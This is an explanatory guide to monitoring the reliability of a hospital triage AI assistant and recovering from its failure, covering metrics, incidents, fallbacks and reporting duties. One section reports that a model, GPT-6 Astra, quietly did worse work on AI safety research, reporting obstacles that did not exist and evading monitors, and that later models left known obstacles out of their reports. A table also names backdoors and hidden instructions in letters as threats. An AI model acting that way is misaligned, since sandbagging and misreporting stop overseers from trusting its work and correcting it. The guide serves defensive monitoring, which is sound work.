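Even if the approved model is running on healthy hardware, the hospital doesn't know how well the assistant does its job. Suppose it gave the right triage level in 96% of test cases before launch. At 2,000 requests a day, that rate would mean 80 wrong levels, but it doesn't show which patients get them. If the assistant always fails with the same kinds of patient, such as infants, the hospital could send those patients straight to a nurse. If it fails with any patient one time in 25, running each request three times and taking the majority level would remove most of the errors.

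Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not show whether an agent's failures are predictable or random. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated conditions of use and evidence gathered under those conditions. Changing the model, the prompt or the documents may invalidate that evidence.

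### Four measures

The simplest measure is average success, the share of cases that the assistant gets right on a single try.

To measure consistency, the hospital runs each case several times. Rabanser and colleagues score each case as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that are right, and average the scores across cases. A case that is right in four of five runs scores 0.36. A case that is wrong every time scores 1 because it is perfectly consistent, so this score means little without the average success rate. A stricter measure counts a case as a success only if every run is right. If each run has a 90% chance of being right, four runs will all be right only 66% of the time.

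To measure stability under small changes of wording, the hospital rephrases each case without changing its meaning. For example, one nurse might type "short of breath since this morning" and another "can't get enough air, began a few hours ago". Rabanser and colleagues divide the accuracy on the rephrased cases by the accuracy on the originals. But if rephrasing makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, this ratio is still 1, even though the level of twenty patients depends on how the nurse worded the complaint. The hospital should therefore also count the cases whose level changes.

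The fourth measure is whether the system signals its own failures, for example by stating how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. An assistant that attached "96% confident" to every answer and was right 96% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give a nurse no warning when its answer about a particular patient was wrong. A system also needs discrimination, which means that its confidence is usually lower when it is wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, it would give this assistant 0.96 despite its lack of discrimination. The hospital should therefore look at discrimination separately when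 errors are rare.

None of the four measures reflects how severe the errors are. Rabanser and colleagues report severity separately because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. For the hospital, a 4 that should have been a 2 matters far more than a 3 that should have been a 4.

### How reliable current models are

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, one with 165 general assistant tasks and one with 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose.

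Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but reliability improved only a little. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were only rephrased. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination improved only on the customer-service tasks.

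The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of the 50 customer-service tasks originally in one of them. Such errors can make a model look overconfident when it is right. To avoid this, at least two clinicians should agree on the correct level before the hospital adds a patient to its test cases.

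Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on easier questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer, in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and related versions, the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

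Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The researchers also built each family from a prompt that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't predict error rates on ordinary questions. The scores may be too pessimistic for typed triage notes, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the hospital's model is not among the five best, and some weaker models did far worse, including one that was consistently right on only 18.6% of families. The hospital can apply the same design to its own cases by writing four descriptions of each patient.

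### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A system that passes its tests can later get worse without an attack or broken hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this happened to its Claude models in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when software sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it, so some users had a bad experience throughout while others noticed nothing.

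On 25 August, Anthropic introduced the second fault, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

The third fault appeared when Anthropic, while trying to fix something else, rewrote the code that picks each token and removed an old workaround it thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Without it, the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the error could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. The company published the share of requests affected for the first fault only.

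The company's evaluations missed all this. They were noisy and didn't capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change.

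Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers that answer real users. It also added a test for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating complaints. The hospital can apply the main lesson with little effort by sending its test cases to every server through the same route as the nurses' requests.

### A second case in 2026

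It happened again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* gives the details:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Its own tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. It reversed the change on 7 April.
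- On 26 March, it introduced a change that should have deleted old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity. A coding error deleted it again on every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

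These changes looked like normal variation because they affected different users at different times. Some users had measured a decline before the company confirmed it. Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model was reasoning less deeply, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. But she dated the decline to the start of the year, two months before the first of the three changes. Others disputed the evidence. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that some widely shared benchmark results came from different sets of tests.

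The company had made all three changes itself, so a signature check would have accepted them. The Decoder reports that every change to the system prompt must now pass a broad set of tests, and that riskier changes will reach users gradually. The hospital should also run all its test cases before it signs a new prompt, even if the change is a single line about length.

### When a model does less without telling anyone

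A model can also do worse work on certain topics. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on AI safety research. Staff had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

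To test this, OpenAI made pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one task look like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

Open refusals explain little of the gap, which IT之家 reports was still 5 percentage points without them. It fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI also removed every attempt in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful increased the gap by half. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it has not found the exact cause. thezvi notes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms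 on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

Nobody has shown the same effect in triage, but the hospital can test for it in the same way. It could write two versions of a case in which a patient is breathing poorly after taking too many opioid tablets, with the tablets prescribed in one version and bought illegally in the other. Both versions should get the same triage level.

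The case also shows why a system's own reports are weak evidence of whether it has failed. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less reliable in explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The serving software should therefore alert the nurse if the search through the guidelines fails, whether or not the model mentions the failure.

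### A monitoring routine

The hospital needs four sources of information, because each misses something that another can catch.

The hospital can reuse the 200 invented patients from its checks of the running model, this time under normal settings and with levels clinicians have agreed on. If it writes four descriptions of each patient and uses a different one each day, it will have results for every description after four days and can also calculate consistency after a few weeks. Because the cases never change, a lasting fall in the results means something in the system has changed. A case that was right for 100 days and then fails three days in a row is worth checking, even if the average has hardly moved. But the hospital cannot use fixed cases to detect changes in its real patients.

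To measure reliability in daily use, clinicians have to grade a random sample of real requests without first seeing the level the assistant assigned. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British medical examination in which the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. That 4% is as large as the assistant's whole error rate, so a new grader could make the assistant seem to improve or decline. The hospital can guard against this by mixing some of last month's cases into each new batch without identifying them to the graders.

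Software can monitor all 2,000 daily requests for changes without grading any answers. For inputs, it can track patients' ages, their complaints and the length of the notes. For outputs, Pan and colleagues suggest tracking how often the system declines to answer and how often people override it. The hospital can also track the share of patients given each triage level. Suppose 15% of patients normally get level 2, or 300 a day. If an alarm goes off when the count is more than three standard deviations from the average, below 252 or above 348, chance alone would trigger it about once a year. With 20 such measures, there would be about 20 false alarms a year. Weekends and flu seasons cause real swings, so the hospital should set the limits from its own past data.

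Finally, nurses need a quick way to report a wrong level, such as a button next to it. The hospital should record the number of requests as well as reports, because ten reports in a quiet week may mean a higher error rate than fifteen in a busy one.

### How many cases to grade

Suppose the assistant's error rate rises from 4% to 6%. To notice this by comparing two periods, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise (called 80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital has to grade approximately this many cases in each period:

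n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

With p = 0.04 and q = 0.06, this gives 7.84 × 0.0948 / 0.0004, or about 1,860.

If a clinician needs three minutes per case, that is 93 hours of work. Spread over a month, it means 62 cases and about three hours a day. At €80 an hour (an invented figure), it would cost about €7,400 a month. Meanwhile the higher error rate produces 40 extra wrong levels a day, or 1,200 in the month it takes to collect the sample. Smaller samples are cheaper but miss more:

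| Graded cases per period | Hours of grading | Chance of noticing a rise from 4% to 6% | Error rate it would notice with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 15% | 11% |
| 500 | 25 | 31% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 54% | 6.8% |
| 1,860 | 93 | 80% | 6.0% |

A hospital that grades 200 cases a month would therefore probably miss a doubling of the error rate, so it learns very little from finding no significant change.

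Once the hospital has a long enough record of graded cases to know its normal rate almost exactly, it needs to grade only about 850 cases from each new period.

The hospital needs more cases if errors come in clusters, as they often do, because the formula assumes that errors are independent. Pan and colleagues examined how often self-driving cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as counts of independent events would, and once the researchers allowed for this, an apparent improvement could have been due to chance. If triage errors cluster to the same degree, the hospital needs about twice as many cases.

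Faults that affect few requests are almost impossible to find by grading. If a fault like the first one at Anthropic spoiled the answers to 0.8% of requests, it would raise the error rate from 4% to about 4.8%, and the hospital would have to grade about 11,000 cases in each period to notice. The hospital would find such a fault much sooner by sending test cases to each server.

It seems reasonable to grade about 60 cases a day in the first months, to establish the normal error rate, and about 30 a day after that. The hospital should also grade every case in which a nurse overrode the assistant. Those cases are a good place to find the most dangerous errors, but the hospital can't use them to estimate the error rate because nurses don't pick them at random.

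### Telling tampering from drift

In these data, an attack can look like ordinary drift. An attacker's edit to a guideline on breathlessness and an ageing population both lead to more 4s for breathless patients. The speed of the change only partly helps tell them apart, because a sudden rise can come from an approved update, as it did at Anthropic, and an intruder can cause a gradual one by making one small edit a week.

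The most informative check is to restore the last approved version on a separate computer and give it the recent cases that went wrong. Each case should run several times. If the approved version gets them right, something in the live system has changed. If it makes the same errors, the cause lies in the patients, the letters or the graders, or was already there when the hospital approved the system. Together with the hashes and the fixed test cases, this separates most causes:

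| Cause | Hashes of stored files | Fixed test cases | Approved version on recent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | Match | Unchanged | Same errors |
| Approved change with a side effect | Match the new version | Probably worse | Earlier version does better |
| Tampered guideline | Differ | Worse if a case uses that guideline | Does better |
| Hidden instructions in referral letters | Match | Unchanged | Same errors, mostly with letters from a few practices |
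| Backdoor triggered by a date | Match | Worse from that date | Same errors until someone sets the clock back |
| Stricter graders | Match | Unchanged | Same answers, but old cases now get worse grades too |

A different hash doesn't prove an attack, though the logs may show who changed the file and from which computer. An attack is also possible when the hashes match, because someone using an editor's stolen password could submit a false guideline and a careless colleague could approve it, so that it gets signed. The hospital would then find only that an earlier version does better, and it should look at which documents the assistant retrieved for the patients it got wrong. An ageing population should cause errors across many medical complaints and documents, while a single false guideline will keep turning up in the same kind of case.

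The hospital should compare the hashes first, because this takes minutes, while a graded comparison takes weeks.

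## Preparing for complete failure and recovery

Sooner or later the assistant will stop altogether, either because a check fails and the hospital switches it off or because something outside the hospital's control takes it down. When that happens, patients will keep arriving at a rate of about 83 an hour.

### How an AI application disappears

The causes differ in how long they last and in which replacements fail with them:

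- **Power cuts and hardware faults** usually last minutes or hours, and stop everything in the same room.
- **Cloud outages** stop rented models and rented tools. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the connector through which its model Claude reads Microsoft 365 mail and calendars had returned errors for more than 24 hours because of a fault at Microsoft.
- **Updates** can do as much damage as attacks. On 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off the network. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, and full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers.
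- **Floods of requests**, hostile or not, keep the server too busy to answer real users.
- **Destroyed or encrypted files** can stop an application for weeks. Attackers often encrypt files to demand a ransom.
- **A supplier's bankruptcy** can end a rented service for good. Downloaded weights keep working, but nobody repairs the software around them.
- **A government order** can remove a model that has no technical fault.

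The hospital runs the model on its own servers, so it is most exposed to power cuts, hardware faults, its own updates and destroyed files. A hospital that rents its model has to plan for every failure on the list.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Repairing the original fault may take only a small part of an outage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* how a fault that engineers fixed in under three hours led to an outage of more than 14 hours. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on.

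Programs find DynamoDB through an entry in DNS, the internet's address directory. Three independent programs update this entry, so that the failure of one does no harm. Shortly before midnight on 19 October, one of them was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new version of the entry with an old one. Another then deleted the old version because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. The fault could occur only because several programs were doing the same job. The software couldn't repair the entry, so engineers had to do it by hand, finishing at 2:25 a.m.

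Customers still had trouble starting new servers. The system that manages AWS's physical machines had lost its connections to many of them and tried to reconnect to them all. This took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. From 4:14 a.m., engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the system, which cleared the queue. Later that morning, automatic health checks wrongly took working equipment out of service until engineers switched off automatic failover. AWS says the outage ended at 2:20 p.m., though it did not finish restoring some customers' databases until the next morning.

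Customers also could not open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a component there sent it invalid account data. AWS had designed the site to cope with a component that failed to respond, but not with one that returned invalid data.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. A customer who planned to rent a spare server in an emergency might not have got one, so a spare is much more reliable if it is already running. The hospital should also keep its recovery plan, emergency passwords and suppliers' phone numbers on paper, and make sure an administrator can work directly at the server when the network is down.

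### Two models withdrawn by government order

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export-control order to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

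The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

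A service that is unavailable for 19 days is available for at most 94.8% of that year, even if its servers never fail. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the suspension also covered partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, so buying the same model through another company would not have helped. A customer that had already tested its application with an older Anthropic model could have switched that evening. A European hospital would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to apply the order only to foreign nationals.

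The controls could return, because the letter that lifted them reserves the government's right to reconsider if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Nobody can remotely withdraw the 30 files on the hospital's servers, although an authority could still order the hospital to stop using them.

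### Keep going or stop safely

When software detects a fault, it can keep at least a basic function going (fault tolerance) or enter the state in which it does the least harm (a fail-safe state). Poretschkin and colleagues recommend fault tolerance for isolated or brief faults with a manageable risk. If one fault may lead to others, or the whole function may fail with an uncontrollable risk, the application has to enter a fail-safe state.

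The right response to a failure can depend on the situation. In one example, a driverless car briefly loses track of an object. If the object was far enough away given the car's speed, the car can carry on using the object's last known position. Otherwise it should brake. Switching off is safe for a robot vacuum cleaner, but a moving car may have to slow down gradually and warn others. A triage system can be switched off safely only if staff are ready to take over, so its fail-safe state has to include staff and paper forms as well as the shutdown itself.

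The Fraunhofer catalogue requires operators to assign a response to every fault they intend to catch, and to record the pairs in a table. For each response, they set a maximum reaction time and the point at which a fault-tolerant response must give way to a fail-safe one. Then they trigger the faults deliberately to see whether the responses work. The hospital's table could begin like this:

| Detected fault | Response | Type | Time limit | Test |
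|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two servers stops answering | The other takes over | Fault tolerance | 30 seconds | Unplug one server |
| Record tool fails | Nurse enters the level by hand | Fault tolerance, for 2 hours at most | 10 seconds | Block the tool's login |
| Guideline search fails | No level; nurse triages this patient on paper | Fail-safe for this request | 10 seconds | Stop the search software |
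| One guideline differs from its approved copy | No level for requests that need it | Fail-safe for these requests | Before the model reads it | Alter a guideline in a test copy |
| Weights in memory differ from the approved ones | No levels at all; everyone uses paper | Fail-safe | 1 minute | Load an altered model on a test server |
| Both servers stop | Everyone uses paper | Fail-safe | 10 minutes | Unplug both |

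A server that has failed can't send an error message, so the program on the nurse's computer should show "Assistant off, use paper" if it gets no answer within 10 seconds. It should also clear the previous patient's level, or a nurse may mistake an old 4 for the new patient's level.

For applications that can injure people, Poretschkin and colleagues also require a stop function that takes priority over everything else. It stays active until someone explicitly resets it, so restarting the server must not bring the assistant back. Operators need a good reason to restrict who may use the stop function. A physical switch in the department would let any nurse stop the assistant without letting an intruder on the network do the same.

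### Floods of requests

A server is overloaded when requests arrive faster than it can answer them. Suppose the assistant handles one request at a time and needs five seconds for each, or 720 an hour. The usual 83 requests an hour use 12% of its capacity. If an attacker adds 1,440 an hour, the queue grows by about 800 an hour. After ten minutes, a nurse's request has about 134 others ahead of it and waits more than 11 minutes to reach the model.

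Nurses who get no answer will click again, which makes the queue longer. The server then spends its time on work that is out of date before it is finished, as happened at AWS. The software should therefore drop any request that has passed its 10-second limit and ignore duplicates. Giving each login its own queue and serving the queues in turn also helps, because a flood of requests from one stolen password then delays mainly that login. The software also needs to limit the length of requests, because one very long document can take as much computing as many ordinary notes.

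Protection against floods of requests can fail. On 2 June 2026, a faulty configuration at OpenAI overloaded shared infrastructure, including a component needed to limit requests to its coding tool Codex. The software then rejected legitimate requests as if their users had sent too many. If the hospital's request counter fails, nurses' requests should still go through.

Poretschkin and colleagues want operators to find the application's real limit by running load tests that deliberately make it fail. The hospital can do this on a spare server by raising the load until answers take longer than 10 seconds. If this happens at 300 requests an hour, the department knows that a major accident could overload the assistant, and can plan to switch to paper before that happens.

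### Comparing the fallbacks

The hospital has five main fallbacks:

| Fallback | Cost | Time to take over | Weaknesses it may share with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the assistant | High: twice the GPUs | Seconds, if already running | Same model, guidelines and settings; often the same power supply |
| Second supplier's model | Medium: fees and separate tests | Minutes | Same guidelines; internet connection; possibly the same data centre or government as another supplier |
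| Smaller local model | Medium: one GPU and separate tests | Minutes | Same guidelines and network; probably more errors |
| Fixed rules on vital signs | Low | Seconds, if they run on the nurses' computers | Wrongly typed vital signs |
| People on paper | Low for forms, high for extra staff | Up to 10 minutes | Too few staff, or staff out of practice |

A second copy protects against a broken power supply or GPU, but not against a tampered guideline, a bad update or a hidden backdoor, because both copies would have the same flaw. The hospital can reduce the risk from updates by updating one copy a few days before the other. It should also put the copies in different rooms with separate power supplies.

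A different model may not have the same backdoor, but the hospital's prompt may not work as well on it. The hospital would have to run its 200 test cases on both models, and repeat them whenever either model changes. Using a rented model would also mean sending patients' complaints outside the hospital, and the hospital would need to get legal approval for that before an emergency.

Fixed rules are fast and easy to check, but they can only pick out patients whose vital signs are clearly abnormal, so they might miss the eighty-year-old with a heart attack.

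Paper is the most independent fallback, but it needs more people. If a nurse takes three minutes per patient with the assistant and five without it (both figures are invented), 83 patients an hour require about four nurses with the assistant and seven on paper. The department has to decide in advance where the three extra nurses will come from.

Staff also need practice working without the assistant. If the service is down for 3.6 hours a month, 150 nurses and doctors would each handle about two patients on paper in that time, too few to stay fast and accurate. One remedy is to hide the assistant's level for one patient in 20 until the nurse has entered their own. That would cover 100 patients a day, or about 20 a month for each person, and would also show how often nurses and the assistant disagree.

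The best combination for the hospital is probably a second running copy of the model for hardware faults, and fixed rules plus paper for everything else. A smaller backup model would need almost as much testing and protection as the main one, and staff would still need paper when both models fail. A company that answers customers' questions with a rented model has less to lose from a wrong answer and may do better with a second supplier.

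### What a second service adds

An availability of 99.5% is realistic for a rented model and means 3.6 hours of downtime in 30 days. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% for its Claude API, the connection that other companies' software uses, over the 90 days to 26 August. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the figure at about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this substandard for business services.

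If two such services fail independently, both are down an average of 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005), or about one minute in 30 days.

But suppose a tenth of each service's downtime has a cause that stops both. The shared part is 0.05% of the time, or 21.6 minutes. The independent parts add 0.0045 × 0.0045, or just under a minute, so the services are down together for about 22 minutes. In general, if u is the share of time that each service is down and c the part of that downtime with a shared cause:

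time both are down = cu + ((1 − c)u)²

Adding a third service with the same shared cause would save less than a minute a month, while removing half of the shared causes would save almost 11 minutes. Finding out what two suppliers have in common is therefore more useful than adding another.

Outsiders often can't tell whether outages at different AI providers share a cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, had an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to affected "compute partners". Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, but attributed its outage only to an infrastructure issue. OpenAI blamed a routing error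 that began at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time, 80 minutes after Anthropic's first report. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

A backup supplier may get its heaviest load just when the main one fails. Some users suspected that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, though there is no good evidence that they did. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that companies should map their dependencies down to the infrastructure beneath each AI provider. A customer can at least ask which data centres a supplier uses and put the answer in the contract.

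The calculation also assumes that switching takes no time. If the main service fails six times a month and each switch takes two minutes, switching adds 12 minutes of downtime a month, more than ten times as long as two independent services would be down at the same time.

### Recovery objectives

A recovery time objective is the longest acceptable time between a failure and the return of a function. A recovery point objective is the largest acceptable loss of recent data, measured in time. With nightly backups, for example, up to 24 hours of changes can be lost. The hospital could set these objectives:

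| Function or data | Recovery time | Recovery point |
|---|---|---|
| Triage by any method | 10 minutes | No patient lost |
| Assistant, after one server fails | 30 seconds | Requests in progress |
| Assistant, after both servers are destroyed | 24 hours, on a reserved replacement | As in the rows below |
| Assistant, after tampering | 3 days, or longer if tests fail | Last version before the intrusion |
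| Weights, system prompt and settings | With the assistant | No approved version lost |
| Guidelines | With the assistant | 24 hours |
| Logs | 24 hours | 1 hour |

Losing a day of guideline edits is acceptable because the six editors would have to repeat at most 20 changes. The logs need a stricter limit, since they may contain the only record of an attack. The logs' hourly hash can't restore missing entries, so the server also has to copy the entries to protected storage every hour.

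Once the failure is noticed, a checked restart takes roughly 5 to 11 minutes, depending on how fast the server hashes the weights. Staff who wait for it could easily exceed the 10-minute limit, so they should start using paper as soon as both servers are down.

In three days on paper, the department has to handle 6,000 patients. If it can't, somebody will press the administrators to reconnect a server that may still be compromised. The hospital should therefore arrange extra staff in advance. It also has to enter the paper forms into its system later. Even four hours on paper produces about 330 forms, which take more than five hours to type at one minute each.

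### Recovering after tampering

Suppose a check finds that someone has altered the guideline on breathlessness. The hospital can proceed as follows:

1. **Isolate the assistant.** Staff switch to paper. An administrator disconnects the servers from the network and blocks the record tool's login, but leaves the machines running, because their memory may hold traces that a shutdown would erase.
2. **Keep the evidence.** Before repairing anything, the administrators copy the memory, disks and logs, hash the copies and write down who handles them.
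3. **Date the intrusion.** The first altered file gives only the latest possible date. The intruder may have logged in weeks earlier, so investigators look for the first suspicious login, new account or changed setting.
4. **Find a clean version.** The administrators take the last backup from before that date, check it against the signed manifest of the time, and look for signs of the attack. If the intruder may already have had the signing key by then, they need an older backup or a fresh copy from the original source.
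5. **Rebuild and change the keys.** They install everything on wiped or new machines and close the route the intruder used. From a clean computer, they replace every password and key that the old servers could reach.
6. **Retest.** The assistant has to pass all 200 test cases, along with new ones based on the attack.
7. **Return in stages.** For a day, the assistant processes real requests without showing its levels to the nurses who triage the patients. If the levels agree well enough with the nurses' own, it returns to one desk and then to the rest.

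An older backup also lacks the legitimate changes made since. If the intrusion began 90 days ago and editors changed five guidelines a day, they have to review about 450 edits before reapplying them.

Automated processes can undo a rollback. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI restored its services within an hour of a faulty configuration update by returning to the previous version. But a bug left the faulty version unblocked, and about an hour and a half later an automatic deployment installed it again, causing a second outage. In the hospital, a nightly synchronisation job could also bring back the altered guideline. The administrators should switch off all automatic updates before the rollback and test each one before switching it on again.

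Restoring the software doesn't help patients who have already received a wrong level. The logs should show which requests used the altered guideline. Without waiting for the servers to work again, clinicians need to review the affected patients, starting with any who went home, and correct false entries in their records.

### When rollback is not enough

Rollback works only if an earlier version was sound. If the publisher's model had a backdoor from the start, every backup contains it. The hospital can't afford to retrain the model from scratch, and fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, so the hospital would need a corrected version from the publisher or a different model.

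For a model that keeps learning in use, Poretschkin and colleagues recommend being able to return to the previous version at any time. After data poisoning, the operator also has to remove the poisoned examples and retrain the previous version on the clean data collected since. If the operator restores only the weights and leaves the poisoned examples in the training data, the next training run will poison the model again.

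Rollback doesn't fix errors caused by an ageing population either. The hospital can first try better guidelines or a different prompt, which are easier to test, and fine-tune the model if these changes don't help.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

Two EU laws set deadlines for reporting incidents to authorities:

| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a remedy is available | 11 September 2026 |
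| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | A severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, with the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

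These are the latest permitted dates. Under the AI Act, a provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and it may send an incomplete first report. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. An administrator who immediately overwrote the altered guideline could therefore destroy evidence and create a legal problem.

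If the hospital built the assistant, it must report as the provider. If it bought the assistant, it must inform the supplier immediately, and then the authority. For an assistant that is a medical device, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system for injuries.

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly concerns the hospital's suppliers. A supplier that learns on Friday morning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its software has to send the early warning by Saturday morning. It must also tell affected users, so the hospital should give its suppliers an address that somebody reads at weekends.

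The hospital may have duties of its own under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, which also sets deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for reporting significant incidents. If the intruder saw or changed patient data, data protection law applies too. It would be sensible to prepare one form for the facts that all these reports need: when the incident began, who noticed it, which systems and patients it affected, and what the hospital has done so far.

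### A failure drill

A recovery plan that nobody has tried will probably contain mistakes, such as an old phone number or a backup that no one can open. After the June 2025 outage, OpenAI planned regular recovery drills. AWS had no procedure for one recovery process and is now adding tests of it.

The hospital can run its drill in two parts. In the first, an administrator unplugs both live servers during an ordinary shift. Only the shift leader knows in advance, and extra nurses are standing by. Actors play 20 invented patients, and clinicians have agreed beforehand on the correct level for each. The shift leader ends the drill at once if a real patient is at risk.

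In the second part, the administrators get an empty server and a set of backups. The organiser has planted an altered guideline in the two newest backups, so a team that simply restores the latest one will fail. Both parts need pass marks that the hospital sets beforehand:

| Part | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nurses' screens show that the assistant is off | 10 seconds |
| Stop | All desks are using paper | 10 minutes |
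| Stop | Every arrival appears on the paper list | No exceptions |
| Stop | Staff triage the 20 invented patients | At least 19 correct; nobody with level 1 or 2 sent to wait |
| Restore | Team rejects both altered backups | Before any test request reaches the assistant |
| Restore | Assistant runs on the empty server | 24 hours; all signatures valid; all 200 test cases up to standard |
| Restore | Stop function stays active after a restart | Until someone explicitly resets it |
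| Restore | Draft of the first report to the authorities is ready | 24 hours |

Twenty patients are too few to measure accuracy. A team that gets one patient in ten wrong would still get at least 19 right about 39% of the time. The hospital should therefore combine the results of several drills, and count it as a failure if any seriously ill patient is sent to wait, whatever the total.

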